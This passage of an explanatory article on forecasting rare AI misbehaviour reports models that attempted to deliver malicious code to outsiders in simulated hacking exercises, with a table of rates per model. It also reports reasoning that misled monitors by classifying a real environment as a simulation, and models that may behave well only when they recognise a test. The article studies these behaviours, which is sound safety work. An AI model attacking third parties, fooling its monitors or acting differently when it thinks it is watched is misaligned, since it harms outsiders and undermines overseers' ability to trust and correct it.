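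Such reasoning can mislead monitors as well as researchers. Anthropic used its own September incidents to test monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. After the first incidents, the company built monitors that block suspicious actions, and these caught the behaviour reliably. They can detect an attack in progress without an explanation of its cause.

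Anthropic also searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning. It found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but their rate didn't increase during training, and the company couldn't identify a single root cause. In a separate test, adding more training tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced the problem.

### Equal rates with different causes

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model didn't try, they classified the main reason in its written reasoning.

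| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
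| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have an attack rate of zero, but the reasons suggest that the rates of later models may differ. A model that doesn't attack because it can't create an account may do so once it or a successor becomes more capable. OpenAI's later models did attack more often, at 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Explaining why the rate was zero could have added information about future behavior that the rate doesn't contain.

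The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Nobody made the prediction in advance, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra also wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet.

Low rates for newer Claude models are hard to interpret because the models may have become safer or merely better at recognizing tests. Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. No statistical forecast can correct for this, because a model that behaves well only in tests has a different elicitation probability in actual use.

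### From single answers to long tasks

Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first, whereas the July incident unfolded over many steps. They show how to extend their method to conversations by multiplying the weights from all the turns and simulating the user's replies, but the variance of that product can grow quickly with the number of turns. If the weights for each turn are independent, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the variance of their product after ten turns is 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023. Estimating the average weight as accurately as for a single turn then takes about 1,000 times as many samples. An agent that takes hundreds of actions would need steering that changes each action only slightly.

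Intermediate steps might be easier to measure than completed attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues divide the attacks into stages, from investigating an outsider to delivering malicious code. All eight models often reached the first stage, including the two that never reached the last. Multilevel splitting uses such stages to estimate rare probabilities, and a developer could similarly track how often a model moves from one stage to the next. Reaching only the first stage is a weak warning sign, since investigating an outsider is often harmless.

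Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts while a model is in use. The highest elicitation probability among recent queries would show how close the model is to producing a behaviour, and the fitted line would indicate how much longer it could run at low risk. Using recent queries would partly account for a changing distribution, but it would not have helped with the Philadelphia tip, which came from a single run that nobody examined for more than two months.
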